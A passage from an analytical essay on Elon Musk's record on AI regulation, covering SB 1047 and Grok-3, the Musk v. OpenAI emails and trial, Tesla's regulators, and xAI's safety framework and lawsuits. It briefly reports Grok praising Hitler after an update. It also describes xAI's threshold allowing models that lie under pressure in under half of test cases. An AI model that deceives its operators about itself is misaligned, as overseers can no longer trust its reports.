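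Researchers were divided too. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill and Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. The two men had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the research behind modern neural networks, so ignorance of the technology does not explain their disagreement. LeCun and Musk had disagreed about the danger of AI since their dinner in 2014.

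In July LeCun had recommended an argument that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". Developers of open models publish the trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Once a model is public, its maker cannot recall the copies, and opponents feared that no company would publish a model if it was responsible for what strangers did with it. The final text partly met this objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, and an outsider who spent more than $10 million on heavy fine-tuning became the responsible developer. But the original developer still had to consider, before release, whether others could adapt its model to cause critical harm. For a sufficiently dangerous model, this might have meant not publishing it, a result that the bill's supporters wanted and LeCun's side opposed.

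Opponents also argued that states should not pass such laws. Wiener told Bloomberg TV that he agreed AI should be handled at the federal level, but that Congress had a very poor record of regulating the technology industry, so California should lead. The nine Insight Forums had not produced a bill, which was good evidence for his view of Congress. The objection still has some force, since companies might have had to follow fifty different sets of rules if other states had passed their own.

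### What the bill would have meant for Grok-3

Nobody needs to guess whether the bill would have affected Musk's own company. xAI released Grok-3, the third main version of its chatbot's model, on 17 February 2025. In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI, which tracks how much computing goes into AI models, estimated that training had taken about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The compute threshold in the bill was 10²⁶, so

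4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁶ = 4.6,

and Grok-3 would have passed the first test by a wide margin. The estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the model to escape.

The second test was whether training cost more than $100 million. xAI has not published the cost for Grok-3, but a rough lower limit can be calculated. xAI trained on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At that speed, training would take 4.6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 128 million chip-hours. The total would be under $100 million only if a chip-hour cost less than 78 cents. Cloud companies typically charged $2 or more in 2024, which puts the total at $256 million or more, well over the threshold. In practice chips run far below their maximum speed during training, and at a third of that speed the total would be about $770 million.

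xAI could not have avoided the law by moving. Musk had announced in July 2024 that he would take the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, and xAI's new computing centre was in Memphis, Tennessee. The bill's definition of a developer contained no condition about where a company was based. A firm with customers in California would have had trouble arguing that the state's law did not reach it.

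If Newsom had signed the bill, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. xAI's duties would have arrived in stages.

| Duty | When it would have applied to xAI |
|---|---|
| Security measures, shutdown capability and written safety protocol before training | Doubtful for Grok-3, whose training began in 2024; certain for the next covered model |
| Protection of employees who report risks | From 1 January 2025 |
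| Incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2025 |
| Tests for critical harm, with records and safeguards | Before the release on 17 February 2025, or before any earlier use inside the company beyond training and evaluation |
| No release if an unreasonable risk remained | The same date |
| Signed statement of compliance | Within 30 days of first release or use, so by 19 March 2025 at the latest, and then every year |
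| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 |
| Civil penalties for harm or imminent threats | For violations from 1 January 2026 |

On the cost estimates above, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been between about $26 million and $77 million, which xAI could easily have paid from the money it had raised. The work would probably have been a greater burden, because the company would have had to test a new model, document the tests and have an executive vouch for the result while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Other state duties would also have applied to OpenAI and Google, but they had larger staffs to share the work.

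None of the models xAI had released by the day of the post is likely to have crossed the threshold, so Musk was accepting a burden that was still in the future but close. The Memphis centre, which he had built to train larger models, had begun operating that summer.

### Arguments about his motive

The simplest suspicion is that Musk wanted to hinder OpenAI. Hetzner pointed out that Musk had fallen out with Altman and sued the company twice, the second time only three weeks before the post. The bill's whistleblower provisions, which would have stopped companies from silencing employees, would have been especially uncomfortable for OpenAI that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, told Hetzner that he had given up his equity in the company rather than sign an extensive non-disclosure agreement, and that nearly half of its AI governance staff had left.

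But the whole bill, including these provisions, would also have applied to xAI. Unlike the pause letter's proposal, SB 1047 would not have stopped anyone from training, so it would not have given xAI time to catch up. It would have added a fairly similar amount of work for every developer above the threshold, which is a heavier burden for a company with fewer people. If Musk wanted an advantage over OpenAI, this was a poor way to get one, unless he expected xAI to ignore the rules and get away with it.

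The endorsement also annoyed people who were useful to Musk. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in xAI in May 2024, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen had backed Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk was probably referring to such friends when he said his position "will make some people upset." The disagreement did him no visible harm, so it is modest evidence of sincerity, but a person who only wanted applause would have avoided it.

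A more persuasive objection is that the endorsement carried little risk for Musk. He wrote one hedged post, two days before the Assembly vote, on a bill that had come through the legislature without much difficulty and that Governor Newsom, who had a large technology industry to protect, might well veto. If Newsom signed it, Musk could take some credit, and if he did not, xAI would have no obligations under it and Musk would still have publicly supported AI safety. The post is not evidence of how he would have behaved under the law, and xAI's later lawsuits against other state AI laws are a reason not to assume that he would have welcomed each of its requirements.

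Nothing Musk wrote suggests that he endorsed the bill to damage California, though he was moving companies to Texas and opponents were warning that it would push AI firms out of the state. The bill gave firms little reason to move, since it would have applied to any developer that served Californians.

The record is consistent with Musk believing what he said about AI and saying it despite the prospect of extra work for xAI. His post endorsing SB 1047 is among the strongest items in his public record, stronger than his signature on the pause letter, because the bill would have burdened his own company. But the post cost him far less than his $10 million gift in 2015, though that gift was not made in support of any legislation.

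### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on Wednesday 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, two days before the session ended. Bloomberg Law's early report, *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024), gave the votes as 41 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. The later encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. Assembly members may add their votes after the result as long as they do not change it, which probably explains the gap.

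Musk's post probably did not change the outcome. The bill had passed the Senate almost unanimously in May, and Bloomberg Law reported that lawmakers had largely supported it throughout the session despite the industry's opposition. All four of its sponsors were Democrats, and Democrats held large majorities in both houses. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, so he was not an obvious person for them to follow. Hetzner thought the post came at "a critical juncture", and the margin may have briefly looked thin, because the first Assembly count was 41 votes, the minimum a bill needs in the 80-member house.

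The decision was then Newsom's, and Musk had little influence over him either. Musk had blamed his move to Texas on a law about schools and transgender pupils that Newsom had just signed. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September, one day before his deadline.

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, his letter to the state senators. First, he objected to selecting models for regulation by their cost and the computing used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Third,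 he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

Newsom's first reason is a fair criticism of the bill's text. Officials could have lowered the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so the law would not have covered a cheaper model, however dangerous. A supporter could answer that in 2024 the most capable models were also the most expensive, and that a rule that misses some dangerous models is better than none. His second reason is weaker. The bill was about what a model is able to do, and a model that can help somebody build a biological weapon can do so even if most customers use it to write emails. The setting matters much more for other harms, such as unfair loan decisions.

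The two reasons also call for different changes, since one would extend the law to more models and the other would exempt large models in ordinary use. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener made the same complaint, saying that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. Fortune quoted him as saying that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

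Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI. He wrote that "proactive guardrails should be implemented" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Musk had made almost exactly this argument to the governors in 2017, and Newsom made it while vetoing the only bill on catastrophic AI risk that had reached his desk. He pointed instead to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, and announced that he would work on new proposals with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts.

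Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold, a published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It left out the independent audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

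## Private emails and court testimony

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the suit in June. On 5 August, three weeks before he endorsed SB 1047, he sued again in federal court, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of drawing him into a charity that they later turned into a business for their own gain. OpenAI and Altman replied that he wanted to hurt a competitor of xAI.

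The case made private papers public and required Musk to answer questions under oath. OpenAI's lawyer could press him in a courtroom in Oakland, California, which nobody independent could do at the Senate forum or at Lancaster House. Emails from 2015 also have an advantage over Musk's later statements about that year, because the writers did not yet know what would become of OpenAI. But the two sides chose their exhibits for a dispute about promises and money, so a lack of emails about regulation would be weak evidence that Musk never discussed it.

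### The unpublished letter of 2015

In his complaint Musk alleges that Altman approached him in early March 2015 for help with an open letter to the US government on the need for regulation to make AI safe. Musk agreed, and the two began drafting it and asking Musk's contacts in technology and AI to sign. His account that the idea was Altman's is believable, because elsewhere in the complaint he says Altman only pretended to share his fears, so he had little reason to credit him with the first move. Altman also published two blog posts on machine intelligence that year, the first on why people should fear it and the second on what they should do. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts* reproduces both.

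On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google had better do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. He added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that collects company emails from court records, published the exchange in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

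A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* prints in full. The first four points covered the laboratory's mission, its size, a governing group of five, and Musk's role. On the fifth, "the regulation letter", Altman thought they should wait for the laboratory "to get going". He would then release the letter himself with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. He expected more people to support it by then, and told Musk, "I'm happy to leave you off as a signatory." Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

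In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of the trial exhibits, Field took the fifth point to mean that the new laboratory would write a letter. Musk's version fits the wording better, since Altman mentions "the regulation letter" without explanation, as something Musk already knew about. The email therefore confirms the main part of the allegation, that a letter on regulation was under discussion by June 2015 and that Musk was involved in it.

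Musk's complaint also dates the letter's publication to 28 October 2015, which is almost certainly a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's web page gives the same date for the research letter that Musk had signed, but that letter was public by 11 January, when both CSER and the institute announced it. That was two months before the approach Musk describes, and the research letter contains no request to the US government. Whoever drafted the complaint probably took the date from the institute's page and confused the two letters.

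No separate letter seems to have appeared on that day or any other. An appeal for regulation from Musk, Altman and their well-connected friends would have been news. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the institute's announcement, lists 13 outlets that had covered the much milder research letter. When Musk told Joe Rogan in 2018 about his failed attempts to get AI regulated, he listed only his efforts with Obama, Congress and the governors.

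Musk's "Agree on all" is harder to interpret. One of Altman's points was a question, whether Musk would do more than help govern the laboratory, so Musk was probably approving the plan in general. He also did not always read closely what Altman sent him. According to the trial notes copied by techyes, he admitted in 2026 that he had not read all of a 2018 term sheet, apparently four pages long, for OpenAI's for-profit arm. The email also doesn't show whose idea it was to omit Musk's name. Altman may have been responding to a wish Musk had already expressed, or making a polite offer to a busy man.

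Still, Musk accepted the delay in a three-word reply. Two years later he told the governors that regulation takes so long that it has to begin before the harm is visible, and by that reasoning waiting had a downside. He was willing to take other public positions, and the letter on autonomous weapons came out with his signature 34 days after the email. He publicly supported a ban on machines that none of his companies sold, while agreeing to hold back a request for rules that could have covered his future laboratory. He made no prominent public request for general AI regulation between his answer at MIT in October 2014 and the governors' session in July 2017.

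Altman's reason for waiting had some merit, because people who had just opened a laboratory would have been asking for constraints on themselves, which is more persuasive than outsiders asking for constraints on Google. But OpenAI opened in December 2015, and the letter still did not appear. Musk and Altman drafted the opening of the launch announcement together that month. Field quotes Musk's view that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and their drafts dealt with the laboratory's mission, funding and pay. Altman was mainly responsible for the failure to publish the letter, since he had agreed to do it, but Musk, as co-chair, could have reminded him. Musk's complaint quotes the first and third points of the June email but leaves out the fifth, in which Altman proposed the delay.

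### Safeguards inside the laboratory

In the months after June, Musk and Altman discussed a different protection against dangerous AI, keeping the laboratory under the control of a few people they trusted. In October 2015 Altman suggested a "Safety Board", starting with himself and Musk, that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The board would have worked a little like a licensing body, since it would have had to approve such releases, but its members would have been the laboratory's own founders.

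In November Musk offered OpenAI as much of his time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". The message is some of the best evidence that Musk meant his public warnings, because he was writing privately to a partner who already agreed with him and used nearly the same words as he had at MIT. However, the action he had in mind was building a laboratory, and he had doubts about that. In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for an early unit of a new supercomputer, he described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

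By the summer of 2017 Musk wanted much more control. In the weeks after he urged the governors to create a regulator, he was negotiating with Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, over a for-profit company. Field reports that one proposal gave Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares and the others about 11 per cent each. Musk could also have appointed four of the twelve board members, and the others one each, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

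Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, told him in August that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. On 20 September the two men wrote to him that the planned structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They acknowledged that he had said he did not want this, but said the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He testified in 2026 that initial control was "standard practice" and would soon have shrunk as new investors demanded seats on the board.

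These papers are consistent with Musk's request to the governors. Someone who expects governments to act slowly may want to control a dangerous technology himself in the meantime, and a federal regulator would have constrained Musk as well as Google. But in the negotiations he pressed hardest for a safeguard that depended on his own judgement. Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk could become the kind of AI dictator he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would be.

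### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk was the first witness at the trial, testifying from 28 to 30 April 2026. Questioned by his own lawyer, Steven Molo, he told the jury why he had started OpenAI. He said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, a Reuters report, quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He had wanted the opposite of Google, "An open-source nonprofit".

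Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was present for at least part of this dispute between Musk and Page, and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, including the charge of speciesism. He presented Page as confident that digital minds would turn out well, a more sympathetic position than indifference to human extinction. Musk may have remembered the harsher part of the conversation, or Page may have said different things on different occasions.

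The emails confirm that both Musk and Altman had Google in mind. Musk's first suggestion for the laboratory's name was "Freemind", which he said expressed the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". But Altman proposed the laboratory in the same emails, for his own reasons, so Musk's claim that one insult led to OpenAI is too simple.

In court, Musk also gave a simpler account of OpenAI's non-profit form than his earlier messages support. He testified that AI would be safe if the people building AGI were "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. But in November 2015 he suggested to Altman an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it, and later that month he favoured an independent charity. In 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink that the non-profit "might, in hindsight, have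 been the wrong move", because it had less sense of urgency than DeepMind. Musk told the court that he had only been speculating in that message. That may be true, but the message shows that he was at least willing in 2016 to give up the non-profit form for speed.

Musk drew no lesson about government from his quarrel with Page. He responded by founding a competitor, as someone who feared a monopoly would.

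### The meeting with President Obama

Musk also testified that he had met Barack Obama in 2015 to explain his fears. He had told this story for years, and his accounts differ on what he asked the president to do.

| When | Where | Musk's account |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Obama was one of the people he had failed to persuade to slow down and regulate AI |
| April 2023 | Twitter | He used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president "to encourage" AI regulation |
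| August 2024 | Complaint against OpenAI | He "reached out" to Obama in 2015 to discuss the issue, "but regulation never came" |
| April 2026 | Sworn testimony | "I really just wanted to warn him about AI" |

In the 2023 post, reported by Fortune (2023), Musk stressed that he had passed up the chance to promote Tesla or SpaceX. The sworn remark that Axios quotes is more modest. Warning a president is not necessarily asking for a law, since a president can respond by funding research, ordering a study or doing nothing. Musk may have both given a warning and asked for a law in one conversation, but the public knows only his descriptions of it.

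According to Axios, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked in cross-examination whether anyone else had ever said that AI safety was the subject of the meeting. He also asked whether there had been any press report or White House statement about it.

Independent evidence shows that Musk and Obama met. Archivists at the Obama Library (2022) catalogued photographs of Musk after a Freedom of Information Act request. The photographs include his White House visits on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015, and a private dinner that Obama held for scientific leaders on 23 March 2015, which Musk presumably attended. The archivists describe the collection as selective, so it may not cover every meeting. Obama also had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015. Business Insider reported in *Here's where President Obama dined with Elon Musk and Marc Benioff* that about a dozen technology figures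 attended.

Neither dinner was a one-on-one meeting. The visit of 21 May fits Musk's account best, although the catalogue does not record whether he saw Obama alone or what they discussed. The date makes his account more plausible because, according to his complaint, he had been working since March on a letter asking the US government to regulate AI, and the June email confirms that such a letter was planned. It would have been natural to raise the subject with Obama. But if he had just urged the president to regulate AI, it is harder to understand why he agreed a month later to put the letter aside.

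Neither Obama nor his staff is known to have said what the meeting was about, so the answer to Savitt's question seems to be no. Musk is the only source for what he told Obama, though others can confirm that he had access to Obama in 2015.

### Whether Musk had posted about regulation

Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted on Twitter or X about AI regulation. According to techyes, Musk did not know off the top of his head.

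Musk had posted publicly about AI regulation at least six times. He compared AI with North Korea in August 2017, and The Verge covered a February 2020 post under the headline *Elon Musk says AI development should be better regulated, even at Tesla*. He complained about the lack of oversight the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, wrote about regulation twice in April 2023, once in connection with Obama and once after meeting Schumer, and endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024. Musk could have cited these posts in response to Savitt, who had mocked the picture of him as "the paladin of safety and regulation". They don't prove much about his willingness to accept a particular rule, but they show that he called for regulation openly over several years, including before he had a company to compete with OpenAI.

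Musk's failure to recall his own published posts is a reason to be careful with his memory, even though it hurt his case. His other errors mostly flatter him. In 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, his largest donation to an AI laboratory, but on the stand he conceded that the figure was $38 million. In 2024 he claimed more than twenty years of advocacy, when his public record covered less than ten. These errors make him a poor sole source for a private conversation eleven years before his testimony. Emails and posts from the time deserve more trust than his recollection, whether or not they help him.

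### Profit as a safety risk at xAI

Musk argued under Molo's questioning that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. On 29 April, Savitt asked him whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit, and Musk said that it "creates some safety risk". Savitt then asked, "So xAI suffers from that safety risk?" and Musk replied "Yes", according to Bloomberg.

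This admission carries more weight than most of his testimony because it went against his interests. It is also the closest he came in court to his 2017 argument to the governors that competition and shareholders prevent companies from restraining themselves. If that is true of xAI, it needs a regulator as much as OpenAI does, but Musk did not draw that conclusion in the reported exchange. He said he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a non-profit into one, which he compared to having your cake and eating it too. That objection is about broken promises, and addressing it would not reduce the safety risk at xAI.

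Savitt then tested how much Musk knew about safety at the company he was suing. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Savitt was using a loose name for a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI calls its own version a model card, so the phrase may have puzzled him. But these documents provide much of what the public learns about the safety testing of advanced models, and Musk had been asking for years for a public body with insight into that testing. Axios summarized Savitt's theme as the suggestion that Musk's concern for safety sharpened "whenever someone else had the wheel". Savitt also brought up a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that Musk and xAI were fighting.

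### The judge's limits and the verdict

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a duty to a charity, limited how far either side could pursue the dangers of AI. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. On the morning of 30 April, before the jurors came in, she ruled out evidence about catastrophe or extinction. One of Musk's lawyers protested, "We all could die as the result of artificial intelligence." The judge replied that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks, and said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

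Her limits also protected Musk. She let Savitt ask about profit and non-profit motives, because Musk had raised them, but excluded the safety details of particular products, including xAI's. The jury therefore heard Musk's warnings mainly as background to his reasons for founding OpenAI. It heard no expert evidence on whether the warnings were right, and little on whether his own company heeded them. Altman testified on 12 May. He denied trying to "steal a charity" and argued that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that the testimony showed how hard it was for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground.

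On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. He had sought up to $134 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

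The jury's finding was about a deadline, so it neither supports nor damages Musk's account of 2015. The jurors also did not have to consider OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the rule that a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI had argued that Musk tried to hire away its employees to build a rival AI business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026)). A ruling on that defence would have been the closest any court had come to deciding whether he acted as a worried founder or as a competitor. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

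## How Musk's companies acted on AI rules

Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept xAI's safety practices out of the trial, so the jurors heard little about how Musk's companies behave when a government tries to regulate them. Conduct is often better evidence than speech because it costs money and has legal consequences, but it is harder to interpret. Company lawyers contest rules for many ordinary reasons, and a Tesla letter to a state agency does not show what Musk thinks about superintelligence. However, he ran Tesla and SpaceX for the whole decade and controlled X and xAI from the day he bought or founded them, so he could have changed any position they held for long.

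### Tesla and the road-safety agencies

In 2023 Musk told Sunak that he agreed with nearly all the rules his companies faced. Tesla's dealings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can force carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles, were partly consistent with that claim. In February 2023 Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars because the agency had concluded that Full Self-Driving could break traffic law at junctions. In December Tesla recalled more than two million because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Both times Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out a software update. Musk complained mainly about the word "recall", which he called "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for a change that cars can download. The agency doubted that the December update had worked and opened a new inquiry in April 2024.

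The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closely resembles the AI referee Musk described at Bletchley in 2023. It investigates crashes, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions they were not designed for. In February 2020, more than two years after the request, the board's chairman said that the other five had replied and Tesla had not. In April 2018 the board also removed Tesla from its investigation of that year's fatal crash in California because the company was publishing its own account of the evidence. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety. Musk may have had reasons to distrust the board, but by the time he proposed a similar body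 for AI, his own company had already shown how little one without enforcement powers can achieve when a company will not listen.

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver-assistance or self-driving systems. The agency was collecting facts before writing rules, which is roughly what Musk wanted done for AI. Reuters reported in December 2024 that advisers to President-elect Trump wanted to scrap the order and that Tesla opposed the order. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by mid-October of that year. Its objection has some merit, since Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically and many competitors' cars do not, so the competitors may look safer than they are. But that is a better reason to make every company report properly than to end the requirement. NHTSA kept the order in 2025 but loosened it.

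In letters that became public in 2021, Tesla's lawyers told California's motor vehicle department that Full Self-Driving was a Level 2 system on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, meaning that the human driver must supervise at all times. That classification put the software outside state rules that require companies testing more highly automated cars to hold permits and report collisions. Tesla had a reasonable legal case, because drivers did remain responsible. Meanwhile, Musk was telling customers and investors that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves.

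On an earnings call in October 2024, Musk asked for a single federal process for approving autonomous vehicles and offered to help establish it if Trump gave him a role in government efficiency. Approval before sale is a form of licensing, so on paper this was one of the strictest rules he ever requested for an AI product. However, he said that dealing with fifty states separately was painful, and he wanted a federal approval so that Tesla would need fewer approvals overall. As with the dealership laws in 2017, he knew which level of government he wanted to act and what he wanted it to do.

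### What lobbying filings can show

CNBC reported in February 2024, using data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, that more than 450 organisations had lobbied on AI in 2023, and listed Tesla among the newcomers. SpaceX has lobbied mostly on rocket launches, defence contracts and satellite spectrum, and X mostly on laws governing online platforms. Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress or the executive branch above a certain amount to report each quarter the issues and bills involved, the chambers and agencies their lobbyists contacted, and a single total for the money spent.

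The lobbying disclosure form has no field for a company's position. If Tesla or xAI had lobbied on the licensing framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, its report would have looked the same whether it supported or opposed the framework. A filing alone therefore cannot establish that a company lobbied for the oversight body Musk described, unless the lobbyist chose to state the position in the description of the issue. It is also impossible to calculate what a company spent on AI from a total that also covers tax credits or satellites.

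The filings also omit much of the relevant influence. Lobbying of state legislatures appears in separate state records, and a trade association can lobby for its members without naming them. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time he works for that client over a three-month period. Musk's hour-long meeting with Schumer or a phone call to a president would not make him a lobbyist.

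In December 2024, X worked with Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn on the text of the Kids Online Safety Act and then publicly endorsed it. The bill concerned children on social media and had little to do with advanced AI, but X's work on it shows what a Musk company did when it wanted a particular federal bill to pass. Musk had not publicly endorsed the AI framework that Blumenthal and another senator put forward the year before.

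### The Seoul promise and the deepfake suit

On 21 May 2024, xAI was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in France in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. This was the closest any Musk company had come to accepting a halt on its own work, but the companies set their own thresholds, and no public body had the power to enforce the promise.

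Six months later, in November 2024, X sued over AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove or label certain deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) about candidates and elections in the period around a vote. X argued that the law violated free speech and conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. A federal judge struck the law down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230.

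The judge's decision makes it hard to treat X's suit as mere obstruction. Musk had an interest in the subject, because in July 2024 he reposted a video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and Newsom responded that such manipulation should be illegal. But Musk had never asked for rules on political fakes, so the suit does not contradict anything he had requested.

### xAI's safety framework

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, in time for the French summit. It was a thin document. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that the draft applied only to unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing. The company had promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline.

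In July, after an update told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, it praised Adolf Hitler and singled out Jewish surnames, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). xAI released Grok 4 the same week without a model card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. They worked for competitors, though by then their employers usually published such documents for major models.

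xAI published a finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025. The framework covered loss of control, the danger Musk had talked about most, and one of its measures was a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A model was acceptable for release only if it lied in less than half of the cases. This gave outsiders a number they could check, but a model that lied in two cases out of five would pass, and its operators could hardly rely on what it told them about itself.

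xAI's critics include the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Musk in 2015 and wrote the pause letter he signed. The institute grades AI companies on safety, and it gave xAI a D-minus in December 2024 and a D in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received higher grades both times.

### The defence that these are different kinds of rules

Musk's defenders can plausibly argue that he was not a hypocrite for fighting AI laws, because he had asked for oversight of systems that might kill everyone, whereas his companies went to court over laws on discrimination, training data and fake images. Someone can support strict rules on nuclear reactors and still object to a law on how power companies write their bills. Musk made this distinction between superintelligence and narrow AI in 2018, before he had a company competing with OpenAI.

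The best evidence for this defence comes from Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission received a code of practice that AI developers could sign to help show that they complied with the European Union's AI Act. It had chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models. xAI said that other parts would harm innovation. Its choice fits the defence, since it could have refused the whole code, as Meta had. One difficulty for the defence is that xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, which includes documentation meant partly for regulators. That is close to the insight Musk wanted a public body to have.

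xAI's choice of which California law to challenge also supports the defence. SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk that followed the vetoed SB 1047, and AB 2013, a law on training data, both took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier, xAI sued over AB 2013 but not SB 53.

### The suit against California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics a summary must address, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate quantity, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers do not have to reveal the model itself or the full contents of their datasets.

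xAI objects on three constitutional grounds. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also calls the law too vague to follow. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the company's description of the law as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

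In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between models, and found nothing in the law's wording to suggest that California wanted to influence what Grok says. He found xAI's trade secret claims too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, so xAI has to explain why its case is different. It also stresses that Bernal did not make a final ruling upholding the law and decided only that xAI had failed to show it would probably win.

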